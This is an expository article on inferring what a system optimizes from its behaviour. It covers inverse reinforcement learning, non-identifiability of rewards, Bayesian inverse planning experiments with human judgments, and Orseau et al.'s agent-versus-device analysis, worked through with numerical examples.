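# Inferring what a system optimizes from its behavior, and why behavior can fit many objectives

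## What it means to infer an objective from behavior

To infer an objective from behavior is to watch what a system does and work out which outcome it chooses its actions to achieve. The system might be a shopper, a mouse in a maze, a robot or a computer program. Economists, psychologists and engineers have worked on versions of this problem, which machine-learning researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a numerical reward and a program learns by trial and error to maximize it. In the inverse problem, a researcher starts with existing behavior and tries to infer the reward.

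The main difficulty in inferring an objective from behavior is that the same behavior can fit more than one objective. A cleaning robot that crosses a living room removes dust and makes a lot of noise. Almost anyone would guess that it is built to remove dust. But every run that removes dust also makes noise, so the runs fit a robot built to be loud just as well. The guess must therefore rely on something other than the observed runs.

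### Origins

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their purchases, an approach called revealed preference. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the similar problem for control systems to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone who sees only the best way of controlling a system can recover the cost function that the controller minimizes.

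Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998. As Ramachandran and Amir (2007) restate it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behavior in a variety of circumstances and of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave algorithms for the task and named its chief obstacle "degeneracy", which means that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behavior optimal.

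Work on preferences has mostly concerned single choices (AIhub, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2023), whereas inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences, in which an early action may make sense only because of what it allows later. Economists also model sequences, under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a good example of how such models are used. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the rate has varied so little that past data cannot show what a lower tax would do. After estimating what Danish car owners want, economists could compute how the owners would behave under untried rates. A record of behavior supports predictions under the conditions that produced it, but an objective, if the observer has the right one, also supports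 predictions under new conditions.

### Environments, rewards and policies

Most of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, in which the environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the robot, a state might record its position, the amount of dust in each room and the battery level.

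A full Markov decision process also has a reward function and a discount factor. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives a number to each action in each state, and the observer models the agent as seeking a high total. This is the usual way of writing an objective down: "less dust" becomes, say, one point per gram removed, and "more noise" one point per minute of loud running. (Some authors let the reward depend on the state alone, others also on the state that follows.) The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that the total is

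$$R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a point today.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An observer can estimate it by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state it visits. The observer's record contains states, actions and next states, but no rewards.

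What connects reward to policy is the value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$. This is the total the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible from then on:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the value of what the action makes possible later. If a robot's objective is "less dust", leaving a dirty carpet to recharge earns no immediate reward. The trip still has a high value, because an empty battery would end the cleaning. An observer sees the trip but not how its value divides between the two terms, which causes much of the ambiguity about the objective.

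### Steered variables and side effects

When the robot runs, it changes the dust, the noise, its battery charge and the temperature of its motor. Even if it always changes a variable, it may not be acting because of that change.

A steered variable is one that the system chooses its actions to affect, either as an end or as a means. If the robot cleans to reduce dust, then dust is a steered variable, and so is battery charge when the robot drives to its dock. Noise is then a side effect, because the robot's actions change it but the robot doesn't consider noise when choosing them.

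One way to tell whether a system seeks an effect or only produces it is to ask what the system would do if the effect no longer depended on its choice. Suppose a loudspeaker will play motor noise all day whether the robot runs or not. A robot that seeks dust has as much reason to run as before, but one that seeks noise no longer has any. Formal definitions use the same idea. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) bases its definition on whether an agent's utility depends on its effect on a variable, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) on whether the agent would mind switching policy if the effect were going to happen anyway.

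The size and regularity of a system's effect on a variable are poor guides to whether the system is optimizing that variable. As Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, reinforcement-learning agents are indifferent to whatever the designer left out of the reward. An agent may therefore change an omitted variable a great deal, every time it acts. Conversely, a good thermostat controls the temperature by keeping it nearly constant.

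### Bayes' rule for objectives

Bayes' rule says how far an observation should shift belief between two hypotheses. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be two candidate reward functions and $D$ the observed actions, with the states in which the agent took them. Then

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)} \times \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

The last fraction is the prior odds, which express what the observer believed before watching. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the actions are under each objective. Their product is the posterior odds.

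The likelihoods need an assumption about how an agent with a given reward would act. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioral model. The simplest model has the agent always take a best action, but then a single mistake would rule out the true objective. Ramachandran and Amir instead use a noisily rational agent, which takes better actions more often:

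$$P(a \mid s,R) \propto e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}$$

The number $\alpha$ represents the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent acts at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches always choosing the best action. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the agent is not exploring and that its policy stays the same over time, so the likelihood of a long record is the product of the likelihoods of its separate actions.

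Now suppose that two objectives give every observed action the same probability. Each action then contributes a factor of 1 to the likelihood ratio, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds however much data arrives. More observation improves the estimate of the policy and may well eliminate other candidate objectives, but the reward affects the data only through the policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) shows that, in the standard model, the starting state, the transition probabilities and the policy together determine the distribution of everything the observer can record. Two rewards that lead to the same policy therefore produce records with the same distribution.

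An objective is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. It is partially identifiable if the data would only narrow the candidates to a set. An objective can therefore be identifiable from one kind of data but not from another.

### The cleaning robot in numbers

Before watching the robot, an observer puts the odds at 19 to 1 for "less dust" over "more noise", a probability of 95 percent if these are the only candidates. The observer favors "less dust" because they know that companies build such machines to clean and that few customers would pay for the noise. Each hour the robot either runs or stays idle. Running always lowers the dust and always makes noise, so it is equally likely under both objectives, say with probability 0.8.

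The observer watches the system run for a hundred hours. Both objectives give the resulting record the same probability, $0.8^{100}$, so the odds stay at 19 to 1. Someone who began at even odds would also still be at even odds.

Then an engineer muffles the motor. Running still removes dust, but it no longer makes noise. A dust-seeking robot keeps running with probability 0.8. For a noise-seeking robot, running now uses up battery and brings nothing, so the probability falls to 0.2. It stays above zero because a noisily rational agent sometimes takes the worse action. The robot runs, and the observer updates:

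$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{19}{1} = \frac{76}{1}$$

The probability of "less dust" rises from 95 to nearly 99 percent. One hour with the muffler quadruples the odds, which a hundred ordinary hours had left unchanged. If the robot had stayed idle, the ratio would have been 0.2 to 0.8 and the odds would have dropped to 4.75 to 1, still favoring "less dust" because the prior was so strong.

The fourfold shift depends on the observer's figures of 0.8 and 0.2, which come from the behavioral model. A noise-seeking robot with no microphone might not detect the muffling and would keep running as before. The likelihood ratio would then be 1 again, and the experiment would give no evidence for either objective. The muffler also separates only objectives that lead to different behavior when it is on. A robot that runs to keep its motor turning would run just as readily with the muffler on, so the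 observer would need a different change, such as a room with no dust, to tell that objective from "less dust."

### How much a single environment leaves open

An observer can name the robot's two possible objectives in advance, but in general far more objectives fit the same behavior. Ramachandran and Amir describe a small Markov decision process in which the preferred action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. A high reward at any one of the three states would explain the choice.

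Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify the reasons a perfectly optimal agent's behavior can fit many rewards. A constant reward makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with any behavior. Adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which actions are best, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this as a choice of units, which seems right. The ambiguity that matters is between rewards that lead to the same behavior in the observed environment but would lead to different behavior in another.

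Which rewards fit a behavior depends partly on the behavioral model. A noisily rational agent with a constant reward acts at random, so consistent behavior is evidence against a constant reward. Doubling the reward makes such an agent more consistent, but an observer who does not know the rationality parameter $\alpha$ cannot tell a doubled reward from a doubled $\alpha$.

Even when an observer knows a noisy agent's policy exactly, many reward functions fit it. Cao and colleagues count the unknowns for a model very close to the one above. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy provides only 30 independent numbers, 3 per state, because the four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining 10 numbers, one per state, correspond to how much the agent values being in that state. An observer can choose those values freely and always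 find a reward that produces exactly the observed policy. Cao and colleagues also prove that if the same reward drives the agent in a second environment with sufficiently different transition probabilities, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. Muffling the motor is a change of this kind, since it alters what running leads to.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that someone who only wants a good policy can use any reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate find that, for the standard behavioral models, the ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but they can't guarantee this for a new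 environment. They also find that small errors in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

An observer may also be unsure of the agent's beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that attributing different beliefs to an agent can yield identical predictions in the situations an observer cares about. With animals, an observer can start with a short list of likely goals, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses in most situations. There is no comparable list for language models, so an observer often has to guess at beliefs and goals together from the same behavior.

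## Where is the dot going? Bayesian inverse planning and human judgments

When a dot on a screen moves around a wall and toward a corner, most people guess where it is going before it arrives. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, tested whether Bayes' rule can predict those guesses. They proposed that people have a rough model of how an agent plans, in which it tends to take efficient routes to its goal. Planning uses this model to get from a goal to actions, and inverse planning uses it backwards to find the goals that would make the observed actions likely.

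Earlier research found that infants of six to twelve months who have seen a shape move efficiently to a target expect it to take the most efficient route again, even after the obstacles have changed. Baker and colleagues turned this expectation into numerical predictions that they could compare with adults' judgments.

### The maze as a decision problem

Each maze is a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three marked goals. A is in the upper right corner, B is in the lower right corner, and the position of C varies. A wall rises from the bottom edge, and in some mazes it has a gap that the dot can pass through.

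At each step the dot can move to one of the eight neighboring squares or stay where it is. A horizontal or vertical step gives a reward of $-1$, and a diagonal step gives $-\sqrt{2}$, about $-1.41$. Staying put also gives $-1$, so the dot gains nothing by waiting. These negative rewards stop once the dot reaches its goal, so it gets the highest total by taking the shortest route.

Let $C_g(s,a)$ be the total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing to goal $g$ as cheaply as possible. The probability of each action follows the softmax choice rule:

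$$P(a \mid s,g) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta C_g(s,a')}}$$

This is Ramachandran and Amir's noisily rational agent, with $\beta$ in place of their $\alpha$. Each extra unit of cost divides the odds of choosing an action by $e^{\beta}$, which is about 7.4 when $\beta$ is 2 and about 1.6 when $\beta$ is 0.5.

With a prior $P(g)$ over the possible goals, Bayes' rule gives the posterior for a dot with one fixed goal:

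$$P(g \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(g) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

As with the cleaning robot, only steps that suit one goal better than another shift the odds between them.

### The shortcut not taken

The mazes with a gap in the wall show best how this works, because there the evidence comes from a route that the dot could have taken and didn't. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a dot bound for B pays 10 to go through the gap and 12 to go around the wall, while a dot bound for A pays 11 either way. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the route as a single choice. The probability that a dot bound for B goes around is

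$$P(\text{around} \mid B) = \frac{e^{-12\beta}}{e^{-10\beta} + e^{-12\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 2$, a dot bound for B goes around with probability 0.018. A dot bound for A goes around half the time, so seeing the dot go around favors A by 0.5 to 0.018, or about 28 to 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, a dot bound for B goes around with probability 0.27, and the same observation favors A by less than 2 to 1. An observer who began at even odds would end up 97 percent sure of A in the first case and 65 percent sure in the second. The difference comes entirely from how reliably the observer expects a dot to choose the more efficient route.

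Going through the gap is much weaker evidence. Even at $\beta = 2$, it favors B by only about 2 to 1, since a dot heading for A would still use the gap half the time. Without the gap, the dot would have to go around the wall to reach either goal, so the same path around it would no longer favor A over B.

### Four versions of the model

Baker and colleagues compared four versions of the model that allow different goals. In the fixed-goal version (M1), the dot keeps one goal until it gets there, so any departure from the shortest path has to be noise. In the changing-goal version (M2), the dot may pick a new goal after any step, with probability $\gamma$. In the subgoal version (M3), the dot may visit another square on its way to the final goal, and $\kappa$ is the prior probability that it has such a subgoal.

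They illustrate the difference with a woman who is walking down the street, then suddenly turns and runs back the other way. If her goal is fixed, her behavior is erratic. Otherwise, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or dropped off a letter and be on her way to the next errand.

The fourth version (H) is a rule of thumb that uses only the latest movement to pick the object the dot has just moved toward. It is equivalent to the changing-goal version with $\gamma$ set to 1. In that case the dot chooses its goal again after every step, so its earlier steps carry no information about its present goal. Including H tests whether people need anything as elaborate as inverse planning to make their judgments.

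### Experiments 1 and 2

The first experiment had 16 participants and 99 animations. The experimenters told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each moving toward a goal, and that they could pass through gaps but not walls. Each animation stopped partway. The participant then chose the most likely of the three marked goals and rated the other two relative to it on a nine-point scale.

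The second experiment had 16 participants and 95 animations. This time participants saw a longer path first. The experimenters then marked an earlier point on it and asked which goal the alien "had in mind" at that point.

| Version of the model | Correlation with ratings, Experiment 1 | Correlation with ratings, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal (M1) | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Changing goals (M2) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
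| Subgoals (M3) | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest movement only (H) | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best planning model in Experiment 1 because most of the animations show a dot on a fairly direct route, where all four versions give similar answers. Like the cleaning robot's ordinary hours, those animations provide little evidence about which hypothesis is right. The versions' answers differ mainly in the mazes with a gap, just after the dot has passed the wall, and all of the rule of thumb's large errors occur in these trials.

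In one group of these trials, the dot goes around the wall even though the gap is open. Its next movements fit A and B equally well, so the rule of thumb rates the two about the same. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, evidently because they remembered the unused gap. When the dot then turned toward B, they quickly switched to B, as did the changing-goal model. The fixed-goal model still rated A more likely because it gave the early steps as much weight as the late ones.

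The fixed-goal and changing-goal models also explain an uncertain rating differently. The fixed-goal model matched the ratings best at $\beta = 0.5$, which describes a very noisy dot. The changing-goal model did best at $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, which describes a fairly reliable dot that sometimes picks a new goal. At that $\gamma$, the chance that the dot goes three steps without choosing a goal again is $0.75^3$, or 42 percent, so earlier moves soon become weak evidence of the current goal. An observer may therefore be unsure whether the goal is A because the dot moves noisily or because its goal may have changed.

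The low figures for the fixed-goal and subgoal models in Experiment 2 follow almost directly from the design. Both models infer one final goal for the whole path, so their output is the same whichever point the experimenters mark, but participants' answers varied with the point. The best-fitting values for the changing-goal model shifted to $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.65$. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have contributed, because participants were now told that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. If so, the fitted values reflect what people assumed in this task rather than fixed features of human judgment.

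### Subgoals can fit any path

Baker and colleagues point out a problem with allowing subgoals. A more complex goal can always fit a path better than a simple one, because an observer can add subgoals until they follow the path as closely as desired. For example, an observer could explain a slightly crooked walk home by supposing that the person wanted to pass every lamppost on the way.

Bayes' rule limits this through the prior. A subgoal makes a detour more likely, but the observer must divide the prior probability of "some subgoal" among all the places where it could be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer gives a 60 percent chance to one subgoal, spread evenly over a maze of 136 squares. At the start, "no subgoal" is about 91 times as likely as a subgoal at one particular square. The dot then makes a detour through that square at an extra cost of 2. If the detour is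 certain given the subgoal, then at $\beta = 2$ the detour is about 56 times as likely with the subgoal as without it. The odds are still about 1.6 to 1 in favor of "no subgoal" over a subgoal at that square. A second detour of the same cost, through the same square from a different starting point, moves the odds to about 34 to 1 in favor of the subgoal.

Experiment 3 tested whether people reason this way. Twenty-three participants watched up to four complete paths by the same alien, then judged whether it would go straight to the goal from a new starting point or pass through the possible subgoal. Participants expected the indirect route more strongly when the earlier detours were longer and when paths from different starting points all passed through the same square. They didn't infer a subgoal when an obstacle explained the bend in the path.

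The subgoal model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with these judgments. The correlation was 0.54 for the changing-goal model and −0.03 for the fixed-goal model, because the fixed-goal model always predicts the direct route. The ranking of the models therefore depends on the task. Baker and colleagues think participants also inferred what kind of goal suited the animations. In each experiment, the model that best matched participants' judgments also gave the animated paths the highest probability.

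### What the participants already knew

The experimenters told participants in advance that the dots were agents, which an observer outside the laboratory may have to work out. In Experiments 1 and 2 they also marked the possible goals with letters, and choosing among A, B and C is far easier than choosing among everything a moving object might be trying to do. For the models, the researchers also supplied the penalty for each step and the choice rule. Baker and colleagues think it plausible that people bring similar assumptions to the task, but they did not test this.

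A high correlation also shows only that the model's judgments matched the participants', and both could be wrong about the goal. The experimenters made each path by choosing a destination and then a route. In some mazes with a gap in the wall, they chose B as the destination but sent the dot around the wall. For part of those paths, the participants and the changing-goal model both rated A more likely than B. That was reasonable, because an efficient dot heading for B would have used the gap. It was still wrong, since the destination was B, but the agreement raised the model's correlation.

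### From dots to other agents

In *Help or Hinder*, also from 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues extended inverse planning to goals that concern another agent. In their model, a large agent that wants to help a small one receives a reward proportional to the small agent's expected reward, minus the cost of its own moves. For a hindering agent, the constant of proportionality is negative. The same definition of helping covers pushing the small agent onto a flower and moving a boulder out of its way, although the actions look different. In the second case, the boulder's position is a variable that the large agent steers as a means to the small agent's success. Across 96 video clips, the model's predictions correlated 0.83 with the judgments of 20 participants. A model built on ten visual cues, such as distance and movement, reached 0.77, even though the researchers had fitted it to those same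 participants' judgments.

Researchers still use the method to study human judgment. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants inferred how close two people were from whether they shared food and how risky the sharing was. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, replace the dot with a body that handles objects. A plan's probability still falls exponentially, here with the kinetic energy the plan takes. The model includes a simulation of gravity, so it can account for why someone might lift one block to let the blocks resting on it drop into place. It predicted people's judgments better than a version without the simulation and better than OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.

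### Who lists the possible goals?

In most of this work, researchers still write down the possible goals in advance. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) instead infers short computer programs that can express subgoals and their order. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a written description of a situation and proposes a few possible values for each unknown, such as what a person wants or believes. It also estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule.

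AutoToM starts with as few unknowns as possible and adds more if the answer remains too uncertain. In one test story, a florist named Kavya has seen fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The initial analysis leaves out her action and gives a probability of 0.50. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal, which help because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she believed were damaged.

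AutoToM answered an average of 81 percent of questions correctly across five sets of test questions, while GPT-4o, the language model it used, averaged 63 percent on its own. Unlike the ratings of the dots, these questions have correct answers, which the test designers set when they wrote the stories. But AutoToM decides whether to add an unknown by weighing the extra complexity against the gain in certainty, and a more certain answer isn't necessarily more accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and can misjudge probabilities when several hypotheses are similar. Bayes' rule can't recover the true goal if the language model doesn't propose it.

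### Learning how a particular agent behaves

Another assumption is that agents prefer short routes. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two equally short routes lead to the store, and the person always takes the one that starts north, through a park. One morning the person walks east. An observer who knows only the map can't tell which destination the person is heading for, because walking east is an efficient start to both trips, but one who also knows the person's habit will guess the workplace.

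GRAIL learns such habits from examples. It trains a separate policy for each candidate goal on past trips toward that goal, then checks which policy best matches the new movements. Elhadad and colleagues recreated the park example in a small grid and gave the methods only the first 20 to 40 percent of each path. GRAIL identified the goal perfectly, while a method that had learned efficient routes by trial and error scored only 0.3 to 0.5 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect. When the agents took shortest paths and only the first tenth was visible, the trial-and-error method did better than GRAIL with two or four candidate goals.

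GRAIL needs examples labeled with the correct goal. Someone must already know where the person was going on earlier trips, and the new goal must be on the list. This suits a household robot that has watched its owner for months, but it helps little with an unfamiliar system whose goals nobody knows yet.

### Predicting actions without inferring a goal

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, question whether an observer needs to infer an agent's goal to predict its behavior. Predicting what a pedestrian will do at a crosswalk, for example, usually only requires knowing that people wait for the green light and then go. The paper's method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short programs that could have produced the observed behavior. It then weighs the programs by Bayes' rule, allowing a small probability that the agent deviates from a program's prediction.

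In a grid world with six possible actions, ROTE correctly predicted about 33 percent of human players' next ten actions, compared with about 16 percent for AutoToM, which is no better than chance. Both methods used small language models far weaker than GPT-4o, which may have hurt AutoToM more than ROTE. ROTE matched human observers overall at predicting single actions, but the observers did better when the player was pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

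Even perfect predictions of an agent's behavior would not establish its objective. Jha and colleagues built one test agent that follows the outer wall clockwise and another that plans a route from corner to corner while trying to avoid touching colored blocks. In a room with no blocks along the walls, both agents would trace the same loop. A wall-following program would predict either one perfectly, but an observer couldn't tell from the loop that one of them was avoiding blocks.

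## Agent or device? A triangle among four balloons

Baker and colleagues told their participants that the dots had goals, and they built the same assumption into their planning models. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask whether it makes sense to describe a system as having a goal at all. Their example is a yellow triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The triangle might be heading for a balloon, or it might only be reacting to whatever is in front of it.

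In their terms, a system is an agent when an observer describes it by the function it optimizes, and a device when the observer describes it by a direct rule from inputs to outputs. The same system can be described both ways, so the question is which description better explains its behavior.

### Dennett's stances

The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the system will work as its designer intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to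 believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

Almost anything fits the intentional stance if the observer is free to choose the beliefs and desires. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which might believe it is at the center of the civilized world and want to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but everyone already knew it would, and Dennett picked the belief and desire to match. By contrast, with people, animals and computers, the intentional stance often gives predictions that no other practical method can.

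Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance and compare the physical and intentional stances by how simply they account for behavior. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" does not. For a thermostat, the rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

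Their third example is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which plays at a high level without searching through future moves. Describing the network as a device would mostly take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", takes one line. Yet the network only reacts to board positions, much as a thermostat reacts to temperatures. Calling a system an agent in this sense therefore doesn't imply that it plans ahead or contains a representation of its goal.

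In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests why a goal can describe behavior so concisely. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. These behaviors are all aimed at getting food, but Bennett doubts that physiology would reveal anything that all of them share and other behaviors lack.

### From stances to probabilities

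Orseau and colleagues compare the two descriptions with Bayes' rule, which requires a likelihood for each. They don't know which device or which agent the triangle would be, so they take a weighted average over many devices and another over many agents. They call each average a mixture.

A device in the grid responds only to its context, which consists of its last move and the kind of cell in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons). That makes 24 contexts. With four possible moves in each, there are $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, different deterministic devices. The mixture also includes noisy devices, and before the triangle moves it treats every set of move probabilities in a context as equally likely. If a context has come up $n$ times and the triangle moved right on $k$ of them, the mixture gives moving right a probability of

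$$\frac{k+1}{n+4}$$

the next time. The mixture learns each context separately.

An agent in the grid has one of four goals, each with a weight of one quarter. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 everywhere else, and because later rewards count for less, the best moves are those on a shortest route. The agent makes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks evenly among the remaining moves. It differs from Ramachandran and Amir's noisily rational agent in that a costly mistake is as likely as a cheap one. The mixture averages over all error rates $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. If the triangle has made a best move for some goal on $k$ of $n$ steps, the probability that an agent with that goal makes a best move next is

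$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" equal prior probability. If $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities that the agent and device mixtures assign to the whole sequence of moves, the posterior is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

### Six trajectories

The table gives the negative log likelihood of each trajectory, which is $-\ln M_d$ for the device mixture and $-\ln M_g$ for the agent mixture. A lower number means the mixture predicts the moves better, and each point of difference changes the odds by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

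| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes a slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns when it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 (92.14 without a switching prior) |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

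The experimenters steered the triangle themselves, so there is no right answer to check these numbers against. The results mostly agree with what a person would probably say, although Orseau and colleagues didn't test that on people.

For the triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of "agent" with the even prior. An observer who thought beforehand that only one in a thousand such triangles was pursuing a balloon would instead get roughly even odds.

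The triangle on the slow route takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, but the odds still favor "agent" by nearly 100,000 to 1. The agent mixture can allow for a high error rate, and Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the wasted steps. The odds favor "device" when the triangle goes around a loop of four squares. Trying to reach a balloon would not explain this movement, and the device mixture soon predicts it well because the triangle meets only four contexts and responds to each in the same way every time.

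Orseau and colleagues use a switching prior to allow for changes of goal, as Baker and colleagues had found people do. At step $t$, the prior gives the agent a probability of $1/(t+1)$ of choosing its goal again. If the triangle never changes its goal, the prior raises the agent's negative log likelihood by at most $\ln(t+1)$, or 4.6 after 99 steps. For the triangle that turns away from one balloon and goes to the green one, the prior lowers the negative log likelihood by about 62, and without it that triangle would count as a device.

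The posterior of 92 percent for "device" isn't good evidence that the random triangle reacts to its surroundings. It comes from a small difference in how closely the two mixtures fit the noise. The device mixture includes a device that moves at random, and an agent with a very high error rate behaves in much the same way (the best-fitting error rate was around 0.6). Someone who knew that all four moves were equally likely would score $100 \ln 4$, or 138.63, slightly better than either mixture.

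### Ten steps in a straight line

Suppose that the triangle moves right $T$ times, always in the same context, and that each step is the only best move toward the magenta balloon. The device mixture gives the successive moves probabilities of 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and so on, which multiply to

$$M_d = \frac{6}{(T+1)(T+2)(T+3)}$$

For an agent that wants the magenta balloon, the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. They multiply to $1/(T+1)$, and the goal has a weight of one quarter. Counting only this goal, the odds in favor of "agent" are

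$$\frac{M_g}{M_d} \approx \frac{1}{4(T+1)} \times \frac{(T+1)(T+2)(T+3)}{6} = \frac{(T+2)(T+3)}{24}$$

This gives odds of 6.5 to 1 after ten steps and 0.83 to 1 after two. After only two steps, though, the other three goals matter too, because an agent that wants a different balloon might have moved right twice by mistake. If each of those goals also has a single best move, and that move isn't to the right, including them multiplies the odds by $1 + 3^{1-T}$. The odds then rise to about 1.1 to 1 after two steps and stay at 6.5 to 1 after ten.

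"Always move right" is about as simple as a device can be, and it would produce exactly these ten steps. The device explanation still scores lower than the agent explanation because the device mixture doesn't favor simple rules. It has to learn from the triangle's behavior which of the four moves the triangle makes in this context. The agent mixture is given the list of balloons, so it can compute the best move for each goal from the start, and it quickly learns how reliably the triangle makes that move.

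If the balloons are elsewhere, so that moving right is a mistake for all four goals, the same ten steps favor "device" by about 2,300 to 1. A triangle that moves in a straight line therefore counts as an agent if a balloon on the list lies ahead of it, and as a device if none does, even if the same mechanism moves it in both cases.

The result for the triangle that turns at walls also depends on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that an observer might be tempted to say that it wants to avoid walls. But "avoid walls" was not one of the four goals, so the 45.55 for "agent" only shows that the triangle's path is a poor way to reach a balloon. "Device" might still have won if that goal had been included, because a triangle that only wanted to avoid walls would have no reason to prefer a left turn to a right one, or to keep going straight in open space. The goal would therefore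 predict the path less precisely than a rule for turning.

An observer can learn more by changing the grid. Suppose the observer moves the magenta balloon after the ten steps, so that the best move is now up but the cell in front of the triangle is still empty. Another step to the right then has a probability of 11/14 under the device mixture and about 1/36 under the agent mixture. If the triangle moves right, the odds, which were 6.5 to 1 for "agent", become about 4.4 to 1 for "device". If it turns up, they rise to about 83 to 1 for "agent". Either of these steps shifts the odds more than the first ten did.

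### A prior over all programs

Orseau and colleagues also describe a version of their method that covers every computable device. It uses a prior that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, in which a program $\ell$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so "always move right" would start with much more weight than an arbitrary table of 24 responses.

If some program $d^*$ of length $\ell^*$ describes the triangle correctly, the mixture includes it, and therefore

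$$M_d(\text{moves}) \geq 2^{-\ell^*} P(\text{moves} \mid d^*)$$

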